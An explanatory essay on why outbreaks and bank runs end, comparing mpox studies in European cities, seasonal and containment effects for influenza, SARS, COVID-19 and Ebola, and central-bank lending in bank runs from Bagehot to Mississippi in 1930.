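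Studies of mpox in Europe reach different conclusions about why cases fell. *Role of behaviour change in controlling the 2022 Paris mpox outbreak* (Maniscalco, Robineau and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decline in Paris to people becoming more cautious. *Behavior change and infection induced immunity led to the decline* (Gubela, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes Berlin's to both caution and immunity. In a Dutch model, the decline came mainly from immunity among the most sexually active men. *Potential determinants of the decline in mpox cases in Belgium* (De Vos, Van Gestel and colleagues, 2024) found that neither caution nor immunity seemed able to explain the decline there.

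| Place | Fall in risky contacts | Immunity from infection | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 39% | 17% of the most active men by the peak | Caution |
| Berlin | 49% at the lowest point | 58% of the more active men by the end | Both |
| Netherlands | 13–24% fewer casual partners | 57% of the most active men by late July | Immunity, with caution speeding the decline |
| Belgium | None in clinic questionnaires | No clear rise in antibodies by the peak | Neither |

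Some of the disagreement may have arisen because men in one city were more careful than men in another, but much of it comes from how the researchers counted.

#### How concentrated the risk was

The case for immunity depends on an extreme form of the unequal susceptibility described in the previous section. A few men have very many partners, and Rt drops sharply once they are immune. Murayama, Pearson and colleagues (2023), in *Accumulation of Immunity in Heavy-Tailed Sexual Contact Networks Shapes Mpox Outbreak Sizes*, modelled this effect with no change in behaviour. If an infected man has a 10 percent chance of infecting each partner, growth stops once 0.15 percent of men who have sex with men have had the disease. If the chance is 30 percent, it stops at 0.74 percent. In the 30 countries they compared, outbreaks typically peaked when reported cases reached between 0.15 and 0.47 percent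 of these men.

Maniscalco and colleagues tested the same idea in Paris and got a very different answer. They simulated a network of 10,000 men, using a survey of how many partners Parisian men had and where they met them. Immunity alone could reproduce the rise and fall of cases, but only if 52 percent of the men had caught mpox by the end of August. In Paris, that would be about 33,600 people, and doctors had detected 4 percent of them.

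The gap between less than 1 percent and 52 percent comes mostly from differences in the populations studied. In the survey behind the Paris model, 44 percent of men had had more than ten partners in the previous month. With so many highly active men, the virus would still have plenty of ways to spread if only a tiny group were immune. Murayama and colleagues used whole countries, where many men have few partners or live far from any outbreak. Gubela and colleagues point out that 1 percent of a country's men could be a much higher share of the men in a city where the outbreak is concentrated. In Berlin, doctors diagnosed more than 2 percent.

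In the Dutch model, whether caution is needed to explain the turning point depends on the assumed population size. The model assumes 250,000 men who have sex with men, and even without any caution, modelled cases begin to fall around 8 July, about when real cases did. With 300,000 men, they begin to fall around 20 July, which is too late, so caution must also explain part of the turning point. The true population size is uncertain, and either number could be right.

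#### How many infections doctors missed

People can become immune through infections that were never detected, and counts of immune people based on known cases leave them out. The more infections doctors missed, the more of the decline could be due to immunity.

Maniscalco and colleagues assumed that doctors in Paris detected 60 percent of infections, in line with estimates from similar countries. On that assumption, few men were immune, and the best explanation for the decline was that 49 percent of men cut their sexual contacts by 93 percent between mid-June and mid-July. Assuming 80 percent detection instead made little difference, but assuming 20 percent made the model fit considerably worse, which counts against a large undetected epidemic in Paris.

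Gubela and colleagues estimated the detection rate in Berlin from the data instead of assuming it, and put it at 22 to 28 percent of infections. This agrees with the blood tests of men in the city reported in *A seroprevalence study indicates a high proportion of clinically undiagnosed MPXV infections*. However, the men tested came from clinics and testing centres and may have been at higher risk than average.

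In the Berlin model, Rt reached 2.43 early in the outbreak, and contacts later fell to 51 percent of normal. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 1.24 for Rt after the change in contacts alone. Caution therefore accounted for most of the reduction needed to stop growth, but immunity had to lower Rt by about another fifth. This was possible because infections were concentrated among men with at least two partners in three weeks, 58 percent of whom caught mpox, compared with 8 percent of everyone else.

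Paris may have had more of this immunity than its model estimated. The model put the share of the most active men, those with over 100 sexual contacts a month, who had caught mpox by the peak at 17 percent, with a plausible range of 0 to 72 percent. Its simulated population of 10,000 contains only about 40 such men.

#### How fast cases fell

If immunity alone had ended the outbreak, cases should have fallen slowly. In Murayama and colleagues' model, more than half of all infections generally come after the peak. In the Dutch model, cases also fall too slowly if nobody changes their behaviour, although they peak at the right time.

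The Dutch model matches the real decline when men in it have 13 to 24 percent fewer casual partners and stop having sex sooner once infected. In a model of Berlin, cases also fell over the summer even when men took no precautions, but the model fit the real figures poorly, and 80 percent of its more active men caught the virus. Immunity among the most active men can plausibly explain why cases stopped rising, but it doesn't as easily explain why they then fell so fast.

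#### What men remembered

Maniscalco and colleagues checked their result against a survey from early 2023, in which 46 percent of men in the Paris region said they had reduced their number of partners the previous summer, close to the model's 49 percent. But the survey figure doesn't show how much these men cut back, so it doesn't confirm the 93 percent reduction that the model also depends on.

Memory may not be reliable here either. De Vos and colleagues studied people who attended an Antwerp clinic for pills that prevent HIV, nearly all of them men. In 2023, 46.8 percent recalled having fewer partners because of mpox. But questionnaires from the same clinic during 2022 show no drop. The average number of partners over three months was 7.7 before the outbreak and 8.8 at its peak. The share of tests positive for chlamydia or gonorrhoea, which should fall if people have risky sex less often,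 didn't change noticeably.

The Netherlands had the same mismatch. According to *Factors potentially contributing to the decline of the mpox outbreak*, 50.4 percent of men in an August 2022 survey said they had cut their number of partners, but sexual health clinics recorded almost no change. The men were describing current or very recent behavior, so poor memory is a less convincing explanation. Some may have given the answer they thought was expected.

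Clinic records can also miss changes in behaviour. Men who stop having sex have less reason to visit a sexual health clinic, so the most careful drop out of the data. The Dutch clinics asked about the past six months and the Antwerp clinic about the past three, which would make a dip lasting a few weeks hard to detect. In Berlin, the share of positive tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea fell at three testing centres, so the evidence that men became more cautious is stronger there than in Belgium.

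The Belgian evidence against immunity is weaker than it looks. Among people too young to have had a childhood smallpox vaccination, 5.5 percent had antibodies before the outbreak, probably false positives, and 6.3 percent had them at its peak. Only about 260 people were tested at the peak, so the plausible range is 3.4 to 10.1 percent. A survey this imprecise would miss immunity in a small group of very sexually active men, which is where Murayama and colleagues propose it built up. De Vos and colleagues found that antibodies were no more common among people with signs of past syphilis, whom they took to be the most sexually active, but past syphilis is an imperfect sign of how many partners someone has now.

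The study also found that later patients had fewer sexual partners than earlier ones, with the number falling by about 13 percent a week. This could mean that the most sexually active men had become immune, or that they had become more careful.

#### When infected men stayed away

Healthy men may have changed less than infected ones. *Relationship dynamics and behavioral adaptations* (2025) describes a model of the European outbreak in which immunity from infection had little effect. The average time between one man's symptoms and those of the man he infected became much shorter during the outbreak. The paper attributes this to infected men isolating sooner, so that fewer passed the virus on late in their illness, and concludes that earlier isolation was enough to control the epidemic.

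Such a change would barely show up in a questionnaire for healthy clinic visitors, so it could explain part of the Belgian puzzle. It also fits some of the other evidence. In the Dutch model, the time infectious men remained sexually active fell from 6.0 days to 2.6. In Paris, the average delay between first symptoms and a test fell from 8.7 days in May to 6.3 in July. De Vos and colleagues found no such fall in testing delay in Belgium, but that doesn't rule out the change, because a man can stop having sex before he gets tested.

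#### Adding the studies together

In *Dynamics of global mpox epidemics, 1970–2025*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026) pooled estimates from seven modelling studies. They estimated that behaviour change and vaccination together prevented 55 percent of cases, and that vaccination alone would have prevented 24 percent. These estimates don't settle why cases began to fall. The pooled studies all estimated the effect of vaccination, and they cover only four rich countries. The review's search also ended in May 2025, before the Paris and Berlin studies came out. And an intervention can prevent many cases without causing the turning point, as vaccines did where they arrived late.

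The evidence best fits a mixture of immunity and caution. Immunity among the most active men lowered Rt, and caution lowered it further, making the decline steep. Caution probably contributed more in Paris and immunity more in the Netherlands, but population size and the number of missed infections are uncertain enough that this ranking could change.

### What this kind of ending requires

For people to change what they do, they have to see the harm soon. Mpox causes visible sores within weeks, and news of it travelled quickly. In *Temporary adaptations to sexual behaviour during the mpox outbreak in 23 countries*, Prochazka, Vinti and colleagues (2024) surveyed 16,875 people, mostly gay and bisexual men, through dating apps. Half said they had changed their behaviour, and those who were worried about mpox were 2.4 times as likely to have done so as those who weren't. When harm appears late,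 people react late, which is how waves start. When victims hide the harm, as people who fall for scams often do, others may not react at all.

People also have to know how the harm reaches them. In the Paris model, contacts began to drop on 15 June, around the time of a large information campaign for gay men. In Berlin, health authorities worked with community groups that gay men already trusted. People who know the route can give up particular risks and otherwise live as before. Among respondents to Prochazka and colleagues' survey who had previously had group sex and changed their behaviour, 88 percent avoided group sex.

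Avoidance must also be practical. Switching to a quieter shop is easy, but a cleaner or a nurse could not work from home in 2020, however frightened she was. Even people who can take precautions tend to stop when they feel safe. In the mpox survey, those who had received two vaccine doses were only a quarter as likely to keep up their precautions as the unvaccinated.

Finally, people have to stay cautious until the danger passes or something more durable can replace caution. How long the danger lasts depends on how careful they are. If each case infects an average of 0.5 other people (an Rt of 0.5), a thousand cases fall to about one after ten rounds of infection. At an Rt of 0.9, that takes 66 rounds, or about 11 months if each round lasts five days.

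Caution about mpox did not last. By May 2023, 64.5 percent of those who had changed their behaviour had gone back to normal. In western Europe, about 12 percent of all respondents were still being careful, or 23 percent of those who had changed their behaviour (the figure Maniscalco and colleagues give). *The impact of the COVID-19 and mpox outbreaks on behaviours* followed 146 men in a clinical trial and estimated that the share whose behaviour mpox still affected fell from 42 percent in November 2022 to 6 percent in September 2024.

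Europe had no second wave on the scale of the first, because many of the men most at risk were immune by then. Gubela and colleagues simulated the virus returning to Berlin after the outbreak. It failed to spread beyond the imported cases in 95 percent of simulations that included immunity from both infection and vaccination, but in only 3 percent of those that included immunity from vaccination alone.

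In a model of the mpox outbreak in Washington, DC, caution without vaccines did not end the outbreak within a year. With neither caution nor vaccines, 77 people were infectious a year after the outbreak began. With caution alone, fewer people caught mpox over the year, but 180 were infectious at the end of it, because men who had avoided the virus in the summer were still susceptible when they went back to their usual behavior. With both caution and vaccines, the typical number of infectious people after a year was zero.

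## Can a season or a quarantine end an epidemic?

Cases can also fall when summer arrives, but they can rise again in autumn. Health workers can reduce cases by finding infected people and isolating them. This takes a lot of organising, but it has ended outbreaks that had infected far fewer than 1% of people.

### How the seasons change transmission

In countries with cold winters, influenza spreads mostly between autumn and spring, partly because the virus survives longer in dry air. Cold air holds little water vapour, and heating it adds none, so heated rooms are very dry. *The use of ambient humidity conditions to improve influenza forecast* reports that relative humidity in these rooms often falls to between 10 and 40 percent, and that people in rich countries spend about 90 percent of their time indoors. Cold weather also drives people into shared rooms, and school terms bring children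 together. Epidemiologists call a regular yearly change in transmission seasonal forcing.

Humidity may be enough to explain influenza's yearly cycle. *Absolute Humidity and the Seasonal Onset of Influenza in the Continental US* (Shaman, Pitzer and colleagues, 2010) found that winter deaths in the United States began to rise in the weeks after unusually dry air. A model in which only humidity altered transmission reproduced the seasonal pattern. But other causes also vary with the seasons, and *Human mobility and the spatial transmission of influenza in the United States* found no important role for humidity in influenza's spread around the country. Seven of the eight epidemics it covers probably began in the South, several in humid parts of Texas and Louisiana. Humidity could still affect how fast influenza grows within a city after it arrives, which that study did not test.

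If summer cuts transmission by 20 percent, an Rt of 1.1 falls to 0.88 and the epidemic starts to die out. But an Rt of 2.5 falls only to 2.0, so cases still double with every round of infection. A 20 percent cut stops growth only if Rt starts below 1.25, and an Rt of 2.5 would require a 60 percent cut.

Even where summer stops growth, it may not last long enough to end the epidemic. If each round of infection takes three days, a 90-day summer has 30 rounds. At an Rt of 0.88, 10,000 active cases fall to about 220, which is more than enough to restart the epidemic in autumn.

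The herd immunity threshold also changes with the season. If a town's R0 is 2.5 in winter and 2 in summer, its threshold falls from 60 percent in winter to 50 percent in summer. If 55 percent of people are immune, the town has herd immunity only in summer.

### Why summer was never likely to stop COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, many people hoped that warm weather would end the pandemic. Before summer came, Baker, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Susceptible supply limits the role of climate in the early SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*. Nobody had yet measured how the new virus responded to weather, so they used American case records to estimate how humidity affects two related coronaviruses that cause colds, and took a third estimate from influenza. They then simulated the pandemic in cities around the world under each estimate, assuming nobody took precautions.

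The simulated epidemic was about the same size in New York, London and Delhi under every estimate of humidity's effect. Cities in the southern hemisphere peaked only slightly later than those in the north, although their seasons are six months apart. Under the two stronger humidity effects, tropical cities had a longer and flatter epidemic, but it was still large. The share of people susceptible mattered much more than the climate.

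The model leaves out crowding and many other differences between cities, but events soon supported its main prediction. *Assessing the influence of climate on wintertime SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks* notes that cases kept climbing in the southern United States in summer and in India during the monsoon.

The weather matters more once a disease is endemic. The susceptible share then stays near 1/R0, which keeps Rt close to 1, so a 20 percent seasonal change in transmission is enough to switch the disease between growth and decline. That is why influenza can recede every spring while a new virus keeps spreading through the summer.

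Baker and colleagues also ran simulations in which precautions held R0 at 1.1 for a few months, so few people caught the virus and became immune. If the precautions ended near the driest month of the year, the peak could be higher than if nobody had taken any.

### The summer lull of 2009

A new strain of H1N1 influenza began spreading in North America in the spring of 2009. In the United States, the spring wave was mostly confined to northeastern cities. Cases fell over the summer, and a larger wave spread across the whole country in autumn.

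*Spatial Transmission of 2009 Pandemic Influenza in the US* uses medical insurance claims to follow the autumn wave through 271 cities. The wave started in the southeast and took three months to spread outwards. It tended to arrive earlier where schools opened earlier. Spread from one city to its neighbours predicted the timing better than school openings did, and a model with both did best. Adding humidity did not improve the fit. Arrival times are only indirect evidence of what caused the lull, but they suggest that school holidays may have mattered more than warm, moist air.

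The pandemic followed different summer patterns in other countries. Taiwan had one wave in summer and another in autumn and winter, which Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2011) compared in *Transmissibility and temporal changes of 2009 pH1N1 pandemic*. Mexico had three waves between April and December. During that time, its Social Security Institute recorded 117,626 people with influenza-like illness and confirmed the new strain in 27,440 of them, according to *Characterizing the Epidemiology of the 2009 Influenza A/H1N1 Pandemic in Mexico*.

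*Impact of School Cycles and Environmental Forcing* reports that the 2009 influenza virus had subsided in Mexico by January 2010, with only sporadic cases over the next two years. Influenza normally spreads well in January, so the season can't explain that decline. Immunity is the more likely cause. Descendants of the 2009 strain still circulate every winter.

### How fast isolation has to be

Isolation keeps people who are ill away from everyone else. Quarantine does the same for people who have been exposed but are not ill and may not be infected. Health workers find these people through contact tracing, which means asking each patient who they have been near.

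Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out when these measures are enough. Besides R0, the answer depends on two quantities:

- θ (theta) is the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear, or that comes from people who never have any.
- e is the share of the remaining transmission that isolation prevents.

An infected person causes R0 × θ infections before anyone can tell that they are ill, and isolating the sick does nothing about those. They would go on to cause R0 × (1 − θ) more, and isolation lets through a fraction 1 − e of these. Adding the two gives:

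Rt = R0 × (1 − e + eθ)

The outbreak shrinks if Rt is below 1. For SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, Fraser and colleagues put θ at no more than 11 percent, and R0 was about 3. If isolation prevents 90 percent of transmission after symptoms, Rt is 3 × (1 − 0.9 + 0.099), or about 0.6. If isolation prevents only 75 percent, Rt is almost 1 and the outbreak continues at about the same level.

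When isolation is perfect, e is 1 and only the transmission before symptoms is left. The outbreak then shrinks if R0 is below 1/θ.

| Disease | R0 | Transmission before symptoms (θ) | Highest R0 that perfect isolation can contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | under 11% | 9 or more |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | under 20% | 5 or more |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| HIV | up to 5 | over 80% | 1–1.25 |

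The influenza figure of 21 comes from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school, and ordinary towns have much lower values. HIV spreads less easily than smallpox but is harder to contain, because people pass it on for years before they fall ill.

Delay in isolating patients has the same effect as a high θ. If a patient spends two days at home with a fever before going to hospital, isolation can't prevent infections during those two days. Contact tracing has the opposite effect, because it puts people in quarantine before they have symptoms. Fraser and colleagues calculated that in the best case, where tracers find every contact immediately, tracing could reduce transmission by up to another factor of four if isolation is more than 90 percent effective. Controlling smallpox may require tracing as well as isolation, but with influenza there is hardly time for tracing, because people fall ill about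 two days after infection.

### SARS in 2003

SARS infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed about 800 of them. Doctors had no vaccine and no proven drug. Health workers isolated patients, traced their contacts and quarantined them, and by July 2003 the last known chain of transmission had ended.

The virus was unusually easy to contain. Patients shed the most virus 5 to 10 days after falling ill, which gave hospitals time to isolate them before they were most infectious. Investigators had confirmed no infections from people without symptoms. In Hong Kong, patients took at least two days to reach hospital throughout the epidemic, but the delay shortened as officials urged people to report symptoms early.

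SARS ended in the northern summer, and the weather may have sped up its decline in some cities. But SARS also ended in Singapore, which is hot and humid all year. Summer also can't explain why the epidemic did not return the next winter, when almost everyone in the world was still susceptible. A few people later caught the virus from animals or in laboratories, but none of those infections led to another epidemic.

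### Ebola in West Africa

The Ebola epidemic that began in Guinea in December 2013 infected more than 28,600 people and killed more than 11,000, mostly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone (*Estimating the number of secondary Ebola cases resulting from an unsafe burial*). In theory, it should have been easy to contain. Infections without symptoms are rare, and *Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change* puts R0 between 1.2 and 2.2, so preventing between 17 and 55 percent of transmission would have been enough to end the epidemic.

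Funerals were one difficulty, because the bodies of people who die of Ebola are still infectious and mourners in the region traditionally wash, touch and kiss them. About 100 people went to the funeral of a midwife's assistant in Guinea in December 2014. Investigators looked into 18 later deaths in the community and found that all 18 people had been at the funeral (*Ebola Transmission Linked to a Single Traditional Funeral Ceremony*).

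*The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* links 60 percent of new infections in Guinea in August 2014 to funerals, and 80 percent in Sierra Leone that November. These shares are uncertain. *Exposure Patterns Driving Ebola Transmission in West Africa* analyses WHO's list of more than 19,000 cases, in which only a third of patients reported any contact with a possible case. But the share of patients who had been to a funeral fell over time, and after October 2014 fewer of those mourners said they had touched the body.

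Governments and aid organisations built treatment centres, traced contacts and sent out trained burial teams. Communities also changed their behaviour on their own, and how much each contributed is still disputed. The most detailed evidence comes from Lofa County in northern Liberia, which had 466 confirmed and probable Ebola cases in 2014 among 270,000 people. With so few people infected, the depletion of susceptible people had almost nothing to do with the epidemic's end there.

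Cases in Lofa peaked at 67 in the week of 18 August and fell to one by the week of 20 October. Several things had changed shortly before the peak. On 6 August the government declared a state of emergency and closed schools and markets. A few days later the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières replaced a 10-bed treatment centre, which had been holding up to 40 patients, with a 100-bed one. At the new centre, families could see their relatives from two metres away. In July, residents of one community had violently driven off an outreach team, but health workers reported no such resistance afterwards.

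Funk, Ciglenecki and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes*, fitted a model to the centre's admissions and estimated that the share of infected people who sought care rose from 36 to 87 percent. Isolating those people, and burying them safely if they died, prevented 62 percent of the infections they would otherwise have caused. The other 38 percent happened before admission.

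These figures fit into Fraser and colleagues' formula, with e as the share who seek care and 0.38 in place of θ. Using Funk and colleagues' average estimate of 1.5 for the reproduction number without isolation, Rt is about 1.2 at the start of the outbreak and 0.7 at the end. The change in care-seeking could therefore have been enough to reverse the epidemic, provided there were beds for everyone who came.

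They also simulated what would have happened otherwise:

- With only 10 beds, Lofa would have had 4.7 times as many cases (plausible range 1.1 to 59).
- With 40 beds, it would have had 1.4 times as many (1.0 to 2.8).
- With 100 beds but no change in care-seeking, it would have had 1.9 times as many (1.0 to 109).

The ranges are far too wide to show whether beds or behaviour mattered more. I doubt better data would settle it, because preventing infections through isolation requires both a bed and a patient willing to come to it.

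 The effects multiply, so neither has a share of the credit that belongs to it alone.

Much of the rise in care-seeking in Lofa seems to have come before the main health campaigns, which suggests that people there changed their minds without much official prompting. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* makes a stronger case for communities' own efforts, but Funk and colleagues point out that its model leaves out much of the official response. In the capital, Monrovia, cases fell after health workers isolated many patients and began removing bodies promptly. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* lists six reasons for the country's success, including communities' efforts, and concludes that no single factor explains it.

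### One virus in Kenya and Congo

The Bundibugyo virus now spreading in Congo should be easy to contain too. De Padua and Akhmetzhanov estimated that its reproduction number in Uganda in 2007 was 1.55 without control measures. If the number is the same in Congo, preventing 36 percent of transmission is enough to make the outbreak shrink.

Kenya confirmed its first Ebola case on 6 October 2026, three days after the patient arrived from Congo. Within two weeks, health workers had traced and quarantined 127 of the patient's 130 known contacts and those of two infected relatives, according to Xinhua's *Kenya steps up Ebola containment as cases reach three* (2026). By 20 October Kenya had nine cases, all in one cluster, and the ninth patient was already in quarantine when he fell ill (New Vision, *Kenya's Ebola cases rise to nine, all in one cluster*, 2026).

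In Congo, more than 80 percent of new Ebola cases in late September were in people not on any contact list. The Straits Times' *Congo Ebola contact tracing falls far short as outbreak spreads* (2026) quotes the head of Africa's public health agency, who expected about 60 contacts for each of the 7,000 cases so far, or 420,000 people, but the list had 30,000. That comparison probably overstates the gap, since tracers normally follow a contact for only 21 days. At that ratio and about 75 cases a day, the list should have held around 95,000 people, so it was perhaps a third complete. WHO's reported follow-up rate of 79 to 84 percent covers only listed contacts.

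Fighting is a large part of the problem. *Ebola Outbreak With 50% Death Rate Is Getting Worse* (King, 2026) describes attacks on health workers, families who refuse contact tracing, and supply convoys that take two to four weeks to arrive. Before officials declared the outbreak, samples had to travel more than 1,400 miles to a laboratory, but one of the affected towns can now test them in under an hour.

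### Why COVID-19 was harder to contain

About a third to a half of COVID-19 transmission came from people who had not yet developed symptoms, according to an estimate that *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* cites. If the share was a third, perfectly isolating everyone with symptoms would end the epidemic only if R0 were below 3, and if it was a half, only if R0 were below 2. COVID-19's R0 was about 2.5 to 3.

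People who never develop symptoms make it harder still. *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control* assumes that 45 percent of infected people have no symptoms and are half as infectious as the rest, and that 48 percent of transmission is presymptomatic. If that 48 percent applies to transmission from people who eventually fall ill, θ is about 63 percent. With an R0 of 2.5, isolating every patient as soon as they felt ill would still leave Rt at 1.6.

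Contact tracing can make up some of the difference, but it has to be very good. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* reviews a simulation in which tracing and isolation stopped outbreaks with an R0 above 2.5 only when less than 1 percent of transmission occurred before symptoms. Partial tracing does more when R0 is barely above 1. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* models a bird flu with an R0 of 1.1, in which 40 percent of cases have no symptoms. In the model, tracing 40 percent of contacts cut the average outbreak from 41 cases to fewer than 10.

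Some countries contained COVID-19 for a time. New Zealand eliminated it in 2020 by closing its borders and keeping most people at home. A lockdown reduces everyone's contacts, including those of people who don't know they are infected, so it can work where isolating the sick does not.

### What these endings require

A season can stop an epidemic only if the pathogen depends on something that changes through the year, such as dry air, full classrooms or live mosquitoes. The change also has to be big enough to bring Rt below 1, which is unlikely for a new disease that spreads easily. The disease comes back when the season turns unless it has died out or people have become immune by then.

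Containment requires health workers to recognise, find and isolate cases before they infect more than one other person on average. For that, they need symptoms that appear early, quick tests, enough beds and patients willing to come forward. Since nearly everyone is still susceptible after the outbreak is contained, somebody has to keep watching for new cases.

Containment also gets harder as an outbreak grows. Depletion and caution become stronger as more people fall ill, but tracing teams and hospital beds run out. At 60 contacts per case, tracers must find 600 people for ten cases and 60,000 for a thousand. Once they fall behind, they miss more cases, and nobody lists the contacts of those cases.

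## Why does a run stop when a central bank lends?

A central bank's loans stop a run by making it safe for each depositor to wait, whatever the others do. The standard explanation comes from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, in which Diamond and Dybvig (1983) argued that a run can ruin a sound bank simply because each depositor expects the others to withdraw. A central bank that creates money cannot run out of cash to lend, unlike an epidemic response, which can run out of tracing teams and hospital beds.

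### How a sound bank can fail

Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors $1 each. It holds $20 in cash and has lent out the rest. Its loans will pay $90 in a year but would sell for only $40 today. The bank is solvent because it has $110 in assets and owes $100. Each depositor can withdraw $1 now or $1.05 in a year.

If 15 people need their money today, the bank pays them from its cash and everyone else collects $1.05 next year. If more than 20 people withdraw, it has to sell loans, and each dollar it raises this way costs it $2.25 of next year's income. When n people withdraw, and n is more than 20, the amount left for those who wait is:

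90 − 2.25 × (n − 20)

If 28 people withdraw, the remaining 72 share $72, or $1 each. If more withdraw, those who wait get less than $1 each.

| People who withdraw | Share of loans the bank sells | What each person who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | none | $1.05 |
| 28 | 20% | $1.00 |
| 40 | 50% | $0.75 |
| 50 | 75% | $0.45 |
| 60 | all | nothing |

So a depositor's best choice depends on what she expects the others to do. If she expects 15 withdrawals, she should wait. If she expects everyone to withdraw, she should join the queue, where she has a 60 percent chance of getting her dollar. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it, even though the loans are equally good in both cases. Economists call each outcome an equilibrium because nobody can do better by acting differently on her own.

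Depletion slows an epidemic as it spreads, but a run speeds up, because each forced sale leaves less for everyone who waits.

Almost anything that all depositors notice can start a run, including a bad earnings report or a run on another bank. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, points out that a newspaper story could start one even if many depositors know the story is wrong, since they may expect others to believe it. He also suggests that a bank should have a large lobby to keep queues inside, because passers-by who see a queue in the street may conclude that a run has begun.

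Diamond's example shows why people use banks despite this danger. Each of 100 people has $1 to invest and a one in four chance of needing it early. The only investment doubles their money if they wait but returns only the $1 if they withdraw early. A bank that pools their money can offer $1.28 to people who leave early and $1.81 to those who stay. Paying 25 people early uses up $32, and the remaining $68 doubles to $136, which gives the other 75 people $1.81 each. Cautious people prefer this to a gamble between $1 and $2. But the bank has promised each of the 100 people $1.28 on demand, or $128 in total, and could raise only $100 today. To be safe from runs, it would have to pay early leavers just $1, and then it would be no better than investing alone.

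### What a loan changes

Now suppose a central bank will lend the first bank as much as it needs, at 10 percent interest, against its $90 of loans. If all 100 depositors withdraw, the bank pays 20 of them from its own cash and borrows $80 to pay the rest. A year later, its borrowers pay it $90, it repays the central bank $88, and it has $2 left. If fewer people withdraw, it borrows less, and each depositor who waited collects $1.05.

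Waiting now pays $1.05 no matter how many others withdraw, so nobody who can wait has a reason to run. If depositors know this in advance, only the 15 who need cash will withdraw, and the central bank will not have to lend anything.

A central bank is less able to stop a run if it limits how much it will lend. Suppose it will lend at most $30, and ignore the interest on that loan. The bank then has $50 in cash and can pay 58 people by selling a fifth of its loans for $8. The remaining loans bring in $72, of which $30 repays the central bank and $42 goes to the 42 people who waited. The tipping point has risen from 28 withdrawals to 58, but a depositor who expects 70 should still run. Each extra dollar on offer raises the tipping point by one person, so to remove the danger the central bank has to promise $72, far more than it expects to lend.

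### When the loans have gone bad

Suppose instead that some of the bank's borrowers have defaulted and its loans will pay only $60. The bank then has $80 in assets and owes $100. If everyone waits, each depositor gets 80 cents, so each would do better to take out $1 today. Depositors have a reason to run whatever they expect the others to do.

A central bank can safely lend $60, the most that the bank's borrowers will repay. The bank then has $80, so it can pay 80 depositors in full, and the other 20 get nothing. If the central bank lends $80 instead, every depositor gets $1 and the central bank loses $20. Lending can shift the $20 loss from depositors to the central bank, but it can't make the borrowers repay.

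This happens with real banks too. *The Lender of Last Resort* (Bordo, 1989) describes how a failing bank can pledge its best assets to the central bank and use the loan to pay off uninsured depositors before it closes. The agency that insures the other depositors then covers a larger loss.

### Bagehot's rule

The usual rule for a lender of last resort is much older than Diamond and Dybvig's model. Henry Thornton, a British banker, set out its main points in 1802, and Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, developed them in *Lombard Street* in 1873. Under this rule, the central bank should announce in advance that in a panic it will lend freely, at a high interest rate, to anyone with good collateral (property that the lender can keep if the borrower doesn't repay). Thornton would have refused to lend to insolvent banks, however large.

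In the example of the bank with 100 depositors, lending freely removes the tipping point, and announcing the loans early changes what depositors expect. Asking for collateral protects the central bank from a borrower whose loans will pay only $60.

Bagehot also wanted the central bank to value collateral at the prices of normal times. If it valued the $90 of loans at the $40 they would sell for today, it would lend at most $40. With that and its own $20 in cash, the bank could pay out at most $60, no more than if it had sold the loans.

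The high rate discourages banks from borrowing unless they really need to. But if the rate is too high, the loan itself can make a bank insolvent. In the example, this would happen at any rate above 12.5 percent, because the interest on the $80 loan would exceed the bank's $10 surplus. Some later economists, including Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber, thought strict terms were a mistake and stopping the panic quickly mattered more.

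### A lender that cannot run out

For a run to stop, depositors have to believe that the central bank can keep its promise to lend. Grossman and Rockoff (2015), in *Fighting the Last War*, compare a central bank that issues paper money with one that must exchange its notes for gold. The first can print as much as depositors demand, though it may worry about inflation. The second can lend only as far as its gold allows, and a rumour that its gold is running low can make the panic worse.

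The Bank of England, then a private company that also acted as the government's banker, faced this limit repeatedly. During a panic in 1793, it cut its lending to protect its gold. Its gold reserve fell from more than £6 million in 1795 to about £1 million in 1797, and the government ordered it to stop exchanging notes for gold. It did not fully resume these exchanges until 1821. But in the panic of 1825, the Bank lent on almost any security it could find, and the panic subsided within a day or two.

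An 1844 law made it harder for the Bank of England to lend in a panic. The Bank could issue £14 million of notes backed by securities, but had to back every note beyond that with gold. In May 1866 Overend, Gurney and Company, a huge London dealer in short-term business debt, collapsed after the Bank refused to help because the firm lacked adequate collateral.

But the Bank did lend heavily to others. Its governor later said that it had lent half its reserve on the morning after the collapse. It charged 10 percent interest for the next three months. The government sent it a letter promising legal protection if it broke the £14 million limit. Parliament did not need to pass the protective law, which suggests that permission to create more money did much to calm the panic. Bordo counts 1866 as Britain's last banking panic of this kind and credits the Bank with stopping the crises of 1878, 1890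 and 1914 early.

Creating money still has a cost, which Diamond and Dybvig treat as a tax on everyone who holds money, because prices end up higher than they otherwise would.

### Mississippi in 1930

About 9,000 American banks failed in the Great Depression. The United States already had a central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), but its regional branches disagreed about what to do in a panic. The border between two of them ran through the middle of Mississippi. *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression* (Richardson and Troost, 2009) used this border to measure the effect of emergency lending.

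The Atlanta Fed, which covered the southern half of Mississippi, followed Bagehot's rule. The St. Louis Fed, which covered the north, held that credit should shrink in a recession, and it asked banks for $2 of their safest assets as collateral for every $1 it lent. In the three weeks after a large financial group in Tennessee collapsed in November 1930, the Atlanta Fed's total credit to member banks rose by more than $8.1 million, while the St. Louis Fed's total fell by more than $11.8 million.

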